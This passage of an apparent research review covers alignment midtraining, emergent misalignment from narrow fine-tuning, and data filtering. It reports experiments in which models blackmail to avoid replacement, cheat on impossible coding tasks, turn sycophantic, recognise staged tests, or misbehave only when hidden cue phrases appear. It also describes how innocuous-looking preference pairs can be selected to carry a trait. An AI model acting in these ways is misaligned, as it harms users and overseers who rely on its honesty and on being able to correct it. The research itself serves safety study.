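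The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The team drew 2,671 of them from articles and similar sources and generated thousands of synthetic documents about situations like those in each question. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
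|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misconduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker: filtering them out helped, but adding documents about misconduct made no difference on the textbook questions. The baseline's 50% score matches random choice, so the baseline may have had little tendency either way.

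All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the baseline 34%. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training. The post-training data included 150,000 safety examples, but these were mostly about misuse and toxic requests. They did little to address the deception and power-seeking in the test, which made the documents' effect easier to see.

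Training on the documents lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Adding them only in the last 1% of training also worked. The post-trained model's misalignment rate was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when training included them throughout. A developer can therefore add documents to an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

### Same fine-tuning, different values

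Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether training on documents before fine-tuning can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

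Documents praising America could make a model more pro-American whatever the fine-tuning contained. The more interesting claim is that they change what the model learns from the fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues measured this by comparing the documents' effect with and without the cheese chats:

$$I=\big(T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{chats}}\big)-\big(T_{\text{documents}}-T_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

T measures how strongly a model shows the value, in this example by how often it picks the affordable option. Suppose it does so 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% after the chats alone, 60% after the documents alone and 80% after both. The documents add 35 points when the chats follow and 20 points when they don't, so I, the difference between these gains, is 15 points.

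Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as the released materials allowed, with six models and both values. The estimate of I was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, the documents changed what the model learned about America but not about affordability. The effect exists, but a developer can't count on it for a given model and value.

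Li and colleagues also tried something closer to real safety training. They wrote a statement explaining, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and turned it into 41 million tokens of documents. Their fine-tuning data was single-turn conversations. The tests put the model in charge of a company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. These were the average misconduct rates:

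| Training | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen 2.5 and a small one for Qwen 3. When Baines and colleagues re-tested the released Qwen 3 models, the rates were 10.7% with documents and 14.0% without. Documents helped most when fine-tuning data was scarce. On Qwen 3, fine-tuning alone with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning nearly matched the results with documents.

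The statement's explanations seem to have mattered too. Some Qwen 2.5 models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action 20% of the time when the statement gave only rules, 12% when it added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules. However, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that the reasons given for a set of rules made little difference once reinforcement learning rewarded the model for breaking those rules.

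### Claude's constitution and stories about good AI

Kutasov and colleagues made documents that discussed Claude's constitution in the style of ordinary pretraining text, as well as fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories narrated the characters' thoughts and feelings. Some showed a character setting boundaries or handling self-criticism, because the team hoped that the model would generalise from these habits as a psychologically healthy person might. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they did not target blackmail or the other honeypot scenarios.

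Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories, followed by general chat data, significantly reduced misconduct on the honeypots. A larger set of constitutional documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the constitutional documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team isn't sure which features of the stories matter, and suspects that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

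To test whether the format mattered, the team also turned each document into a chat in which a user asked a question and the assistant answered with the document's content. Models trained on documents did better on every test of factual recall about the constitution and made up less. On open-ended questions about values, the results for the two formats were much closer. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

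*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a smaller study, found a large advantage for documents in behaviour as well. A Llama model scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals after training on about 3,000 documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. But the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of format.

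Remembering a constitution is useful only if it affects how a model behaves. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of data, and more data could have improved both recall and behavior. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks, so it did not fully apply what it had learned about Claude to itself.

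The evidence that these improvements last through reinforcement learning on safety tasks comes from four versions of a small Claude model. The three trained on constitutional documents stayed ahead of the fourth throughout.

### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues in a pipeline much closer to that of a commercial reasoning model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about good conduct, trained another on the same number of documents about misconduct, and skipped this stage for the third.

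All three models then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The models ended up about equally capable in science and programming.

The tests fell into three groups. The multiple-choice questions came from Tice and colleagues. Seven chat tests covered topics such as compliance with OpenAI's rules, deception in conversations resampled from real ChatGPT traffic, and the blackmail dilemma. The agentic tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

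| Tests | Good-conduct against misconduct documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Good conduct better | Good conduct better, misconduct worse |
| Chat | Similar on five tests, one win each on the others | Both kinds equal or better on all seven |
| Agentic | Mixed, with no significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

The differences on the multiple-choice questions were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which resembled the documents less. In chat, models trained on documents about misconduct behaved better than those trained on documents about good conduct on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, but worse on blackmail. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, and outside the multiple-choice questions, reinforcement learning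 mattered more than the choice of documents.

The benefit from documents about misconduct seems surprising. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made problems of AI conduct more salient, which may have helped the model learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This is plausible because both kinds describe the same dilemmas and explain why the AI rejected the other option. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, their model trained on documents about misconduct behaved better than the baseline. However, OpenAI's third version had no extra training in place of the documents, so extra training on any text could also account for some of the gain. A version trained on 340 million tokens about another subject would have tested this.

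### Closeness, content and amount

Part of the disagreement goes away when the tests are the same. OpenAI and Tice et al. used the same documents and multiple-choice questions, and found the same ranking. Tice et al. did not test their models as agents because models of that size can't do agentic tasks.

It is harder to explain why both Anthropic and Li and colleagues found large improvements in agentic scenarios when OpenAI did not. The similarity between the training documents and the tests may still explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues' statement dealt directly with self-preservation, the motive in their test scenarios, so the subject of those tests was familiar even though the form was not. OpenAI's agentic tests included cheating on code, a different temptation. Its good-conduct documents had a clear advantage in only one chat test, which was about blackmail. But many of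 Anthropic's stories had nothing to do with threats or shutdown, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's documents described invented systems, such as a data-centre monitor called Astra, making a series of choices. Anthropic's constitutional documents were about Claude and explained its values at length. Google DeepMind also wrote about the model it was training, and its documents improved Gemini 3 Flash's results on most of four safety tests, often adding to the benefit of SFT. But for weeks, document training damaged the model's abilities, and early versions could recite the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Better content therefore seems to be part of the explanation, although no team compared the two kinds of document in the same pipeline.

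The number of document tokens explains little. OpenAI used 340 million, Li and colleagues used 41 million, and Anthropic's first set of stories had 14 million. Baines and colleagues trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion document tokens, and found that the fine-tuning data affected behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of document training did.

Timing might matter more. Minder and colleagues had a model write short first-person reflections based on a constitution, and inserted them into about 10% of pretraining documents. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, either spreading the same reflections throughout training or holding them back until the end. Only the models that saw reflections from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but late reflections were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks.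 On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points for a smaller model trained on less data to 19 points for the larger one.

This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents added late work almost as well. Their documents resembled the test questions, which may be why adding them late was enough. OpenAI also added its documents late, but tested behaviour that the documents did not closely resemble. Minder and colleagues found no benefit on the dilemmas with that combination.

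### What later training does to the effect

The most successful experiments followed the documents with fine-tuning that taught the same values. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations that followed the same statement of values as the documents, and on Qwen 2.5 the two stages together worked better than either alone. The benefits of early reflections also shrank when the later chat data did not match them. OpenAI's model had no safety training, so nothing in post-training connected the good conduct in the documents with the model's own role as an assistant. But safety data can't be necessary, since Anthropic's stories reduced misconduct when followed by general chat data.

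Long training on other skills may also erase what documents teach. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the advantage of documents disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Baines and colleagues first trained models on documents describing AI clerks who follow a charter, then on an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. In the job's training examples, the charter and the lowest price always favoured the same crew, so the models could have learned to follow either. In later tests where the two conflicted, the document-trained models' advantage over a control in following the charter was 34% after SFT but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning.

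Training that contradicts the documents does much more damage. In the same setting, a large model followed the charter 90% of the time after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured the lowest price instead, the rate fell to 13%. In chat, the model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so questions about its values would not have revealed the change. Documents gave more protection in a repeat of the experiment on self-preservation. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the statement of values, Qwen 2.5's misconduct rate was 31% with documents and 65% without them.

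Documents may also be better at creating new associations than at breaking old ones. Few models have learned a strong association about why someone would prefer cream cheese, but pretraining repeatedly links AI with self-preservation. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) found this difference when they used documents to try to change what a model learned from later training on cheating. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) report partial success with this approach.

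The experiments suggest that documents mainly strengthen later training that agrees with them. They can also help in situations that this training doesn't cover, but not reliably. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of only five of the charter's seven rules, documents describing all seven raised one large model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. That was still far below its near-perfect compliance with the five rules in the examples.

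### Whether the models recognise the tests

Document training might also raise scores by helping models recognise tests. Documents about AI systems facing dilemmas could make a model more likely to notice that a honeypot is staged. This would explain why both kinds of document helped in OpenAI's chat tests. It could also explain some of the improvement on Anthropic's honeypots, although stories about everyday conversations seem less likely to teach a model what a test looks like. OpenAI lists this as an open question, and none of the document experiments described here settles it.

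### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would start from one base model and vary the documents and the later training separately. Four versions would each train on the same amount of one kind of text: Tice and colleagues' documents about good conduct, their documents about misconduct, documents explaining the model's own values, or ordinary text about another subject. Each version would then go through short chat fine-tuning and, separately, long reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, both with and without safety examples that match the documented values, for a total of 16 models.

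Researchers would run the same tests on all 16 models, from multiple-choice questions close to the documents to long agentic tasks unlike anything in them. They would run the agentic tests twice, the second time while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated, as researchers have done with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The explanations predict different results:

- **Closeness.** Every kind of document would help on tests like its own content and fade on the others, whatever training followed.
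- **Kind of document.** Documents explaining the model's values would improve agentic behaviour where the scenarios from Tice and colleagues did not.
- **Salience.** Documents about good conduct and misconduct would help about equally, and both would do better than ordinary text.
- **Safety training.** The gains would be much larger with matching safety examples than without them, giving a positive value of I.
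- **Erosion.** The gains would appear after short fine-tuning and disappear after long reinforcement learning.
- **Test recognition.** The gains would shrink when researchers suppressed the representations of being evaluated.

More than one explanation could be right, and the design would show how much each contributes. Repeating the most and least successful versions with ten times as many documents would test whether the number of documents matters, and spreading the same documents through pretraining would test whether timing matters. The timing test would take far more compute because it requires pretraining a new model for each kind of document.

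## When narrow training data changes behaviour broadly

Developers use document training to change a model's behaviour broadly, but fine-tuning on a small set of flawed examples can do the same by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on bad examples of one narrow kind.

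### The insecure-code experiment

The training set had 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant never warned them about it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from the original study in which the assistant also wrote insecure code, but users had asked for it for educational purposes. The model trained on this data behaved well on the same questions. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, which seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

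Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned a reasoning model.

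Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) likewise found no simple link between how openly harmful the data was and how far the harm spread. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen 2.5 showed broad misalignment in 21.7% of its answers. The figure was 13.9% for risky financial advice and only 6.4% for reckless advice on extreme sports, the most openly harmful of the three. Training on insecure code had almost no effect.

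### Predicting which prompts are affected

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is ordinary generalisation, strongest near the training data. To measure nearness, they ran each model before the harmful fine-tuning and recorded its internal activations h(x) at the last token of each prompt. The distance of a test prompt x from the training data is:

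$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big), \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)$$

Here μ is the average over the n training prompts. The distance is 0 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge.

The team then fine-tuned the models in 12 combinations of model and data:

| Fine-tuning data | Models |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, Qwen 3.5 27B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Gemma 3 27B |
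| Bad medical advice | Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Extreme sports advice | Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 32B |
| Risky financial advice | Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 32B |

Each model answered 822 prompts from real users, chosen because each could draw a harmful answer. GPT-5.4 scored how evil the answers were. In all 12 settings, answers tended to be less evil the farther the prompt was from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before the harmful fine-tuning. On 2,000 unfiltered prompts, the correlations for the four insecure-code models were −0.86 for Qwen 3.5, −0.84 for Gemma and about −0.64 for the other two.

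These figures overstate how well the method predicts the answer to a single prompt. The team sorted prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

Two models trained on insecure code were exceptions. For Gemma, the correlation changed sign when the team used straight-line distance, which mostly reflected the size of the activations. The correlation was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps because that model gave few evil answers.

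The method failed when the researchers changed a prompt's wording but not its meaning. Paraphrasing a question or adding random tokens could change the evil score considerably, but the correlation with distance was only −0.23 to +0.07. A direction fitted to the models' evil scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting it requires answers from a model that has already had the harmful training, so developers can't use it as a warning beforehand.

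The format of the training data also affected how far misalignment spread. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions, and insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as advice versions with the same content. This may be one reason insecure code often causes less misalignment than bad advice, since the test questions look more like requests for advice.

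### Whether the model adopts a persona

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, responds to text that quotes morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

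On this account, some of the characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining are malicious. Such characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them along with the rest of their behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a related pattern in four models. After harmful fine-tuning, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity became less active.

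Li and colleagues object that a model with a generally evil persona should be evil everywhere. When they told models to be evil in a system prompt, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08. But the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma, so the average is weak evidence that prompted models show no pattern.

The better evidence concerns the internal direction associated with misalignment in each model. In Olmo, the directions after medical and financial training were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those after medical and insecure-code training were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised that rate to 15.3%.

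*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends the persona account, citing earlier work in which separately trained models converged on nearly the same direction. The two accounts are compatible if training strengthens a malicious persona mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues' results would then be evidence only against a single persona that controls the model's behaviour on every prompt.

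### Predicting the spread between subjects

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule connecting behaviour in the training subject with behaviour in other subjects. They trained five models from four families to give unsafe advice or to agree excessively with users, and varied settings such as the learning rate. For each pair of subjects, the rates roughly followed a line:

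$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here p_in is the share of answers showing the trait in the training subject, and p_out is the share in the other subject. The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a rate of 50% in the training subject predicts 31% in the other, and 84% predicts 54%.

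A single line for all five models explained at least 90% of the variation in each of 14 pairs of subjects. Some of this close fit comes from the wide range of learning rates, which produced models that had learned the trait to degrees ranging from barely to fully. In a harder test, where the line was fitted on four models and used to predict the fifth, the median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. The line for OLMo 3 7B was unusually flat in some cases. For example, its slope from extreme sports to medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

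Weight decay and LoRA, two common ways to limit how much training changes a model, barely affected the slope. They reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope, so for the same rate of unsafe advice in the training subject, less appeared in other subjects. Sycophancy, however, spread almost fully whichever layers the team trained.

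### How far prediction works

Li and colleagues' distance ranks prompts by how strongly training will affect them, and a developer can compute it before the harmful training, but it does not predict how often the model will misbehave. Mukherjee and colleagues' line predicts a rate, but the developer has to train the model, measure the trait in the training subject, and already have results from other models for the same two subjects.

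A developer could use distance to decide which subjects to test, and the line to estimate rates in subjects that earlier models had covered, but nobody has tested this combination. Neither method would help much with a trait that nobody suspected, and neither study tested models acting as agents. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only kinds of advice, so their line may not extend to behaviour as distant as praising Nazis.

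### Whether good data dilutes the effect

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while 75% of the code examples had to be bad. They could also repair the insecure-code model quickly. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on 120 correct health answers instead reduced them to 0.5%.

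Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the two models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% and 2.1% of the usual questions. But with a system prompt to answer as a Python string, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

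The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

Adding good data afterwards had the same weakness. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations could pass the standard tests, but it still misbehaved when prompts resembled the coding data. Even the original study's educational control data, which had seemed harmless, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when test prompts mentioned educational purposes.

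These results suggest that the kind of good data matters as well as the amount. If all the bad examples are code and all the good ones are chat, a model can fit both by behaving badly only around code. Including secure code among the good examples prevents this, which may be why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions at 75% insecure code while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. A mixture that gives worse results on standard tests may therefore make misalignment easier to detect without making the model more misaligned.

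Adding a model's own answers to its training data can also change its behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven ways of training a model to agree with itself, most of which use answers it generated. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy.

### Letting a style spread without the bad advice

Sometimes a model learns something harmful along with something useful from a dataset, and the developer can't separate the two. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to produce the bad behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that instruction, and should behave normally when the instruction is absent.

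O'Brien and colleagues tried to build this association earlier in training, through documents. They created a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of text about AI systems that misbehave when this token is present and behave well otherwise. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the new token in every system prompt. Different versions of the advice were written in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse. Ideally, the model would keep the style in new situations but not the bad advice.

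The method partly worked. In tests without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but no documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The four styles still spread to other subjects, although capital letters and verse spread less than they did with ordinary inoculation prompting. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better and did about as well on the broader tests, without any extra documents.

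The protection was also easy to undo. Telling the model that it was "in quarantine mode", a phrase similar to the fine-tuning prompts, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%, even though the new token was absent. Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, harmless prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could set off misalignment, even when they meant the opposite.

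More documents did not reliably help. In a separate series of runs, the rate of risky advice was 26% with 300 million tokens and 38% with 1.8 billion. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broad misalignment but not risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet dependable enough for a developer's safety plans.

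### Learning to answer like a population

Useful training can also have unexpected effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give survey answers in the same proportions as Americans do. If 54% of Americans call education spending a top priority, the model should give that answer 54% of the time.

Jo trained separate models on eight topics and tested each on the others. With one exception, training on any topic improved the match on every other topic. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions. But training on a mix of survey questions lowered scores on nearly all the MMLU knowledge topics that Jo reports. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over answer letters interfered with choosing the one correct letter.

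A second model was trained on data from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions. Its MMLU scores rose, but it told jokes without the punchline and left about a third of its stories unfinished. The training answers were only a few words long, so the model may have learned to stop early rather than lost its ability to write stories. Checking the training answers for accuracy would not have predicted these failures.

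### What one-at-a-time filters miss

Quality scores rate examples individually, but the effects above depend on what many examples have in common. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,900 examples of bad career advice to compare such a score with a measure of influence. Like LESS, the influence measure compares each example's gradient with the gradient of a target behaviour, here misaligned answers to test questions.

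Training Olmo 3 7B on all the examples gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Influence therefore captures something that harmfulness ratings miss, but the improvement was small because the remaining examples still caused misalignment. Even a random 5% of the data produced about the full effect. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer can't compute one list and reuse it for every model.

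In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used several standard methods to find the data behind particular habits of an Olmo model, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, though not for refusal, removing the 10% of documents that a method picked worked no better than removing a random 10%. They also found that training on a narrow subset, such as coding problems alone, reproduced most of the model's general assistant behaviour. Filtering may have failed because many different examples can teach the same habit, so enough of them remain after a tenth are removed.

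Filtering can still work when a method can identify the examples behind a behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a version of OLMo 2 7B that began complying with some harmful requests after DPO. A classifier applied to the model's activations flagged preference pairs, and retraining without those pairs significantly reduced the harmful compliance.

The hardest case is data in which no single example looks wrong. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduced a way to select such data from ordinary preference pairs. Given a system prompt s that describes a trait, each pair gets a weight:

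$$w=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,s)}{p(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}$$

As before, y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The weight is positive if the trait makes a model favour the chosen response more strongly. Suppose the chosen response is normally twice as probable as the rejected one, and 2.2 times as probable when the prompt asks for sycophancy. The weight is then only about 0.1, and a reader would see nothing sycophantic in the pair, but thousands of such pairs together push the model towards sycophancy.

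*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested this on public preference data with five models. All five showed more of the target trait (sycophancy or misalignment) after DPO on the selected pairs than after DPO on random pairs. Some hidden signals transfer less well between models. In experiments that Anthropic describes, one model's preference for an animal could pass to another through lists of numbers, but not reliably when the two had different base models.

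Developers therefore need to test a dataset's overall effect by briefly training a model on it and examining the model. Some of the tests should copy the format and subject of the training data, because hidden misalignment tends to appear there. Monitoring internal features may reveal a problem earlier. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests.
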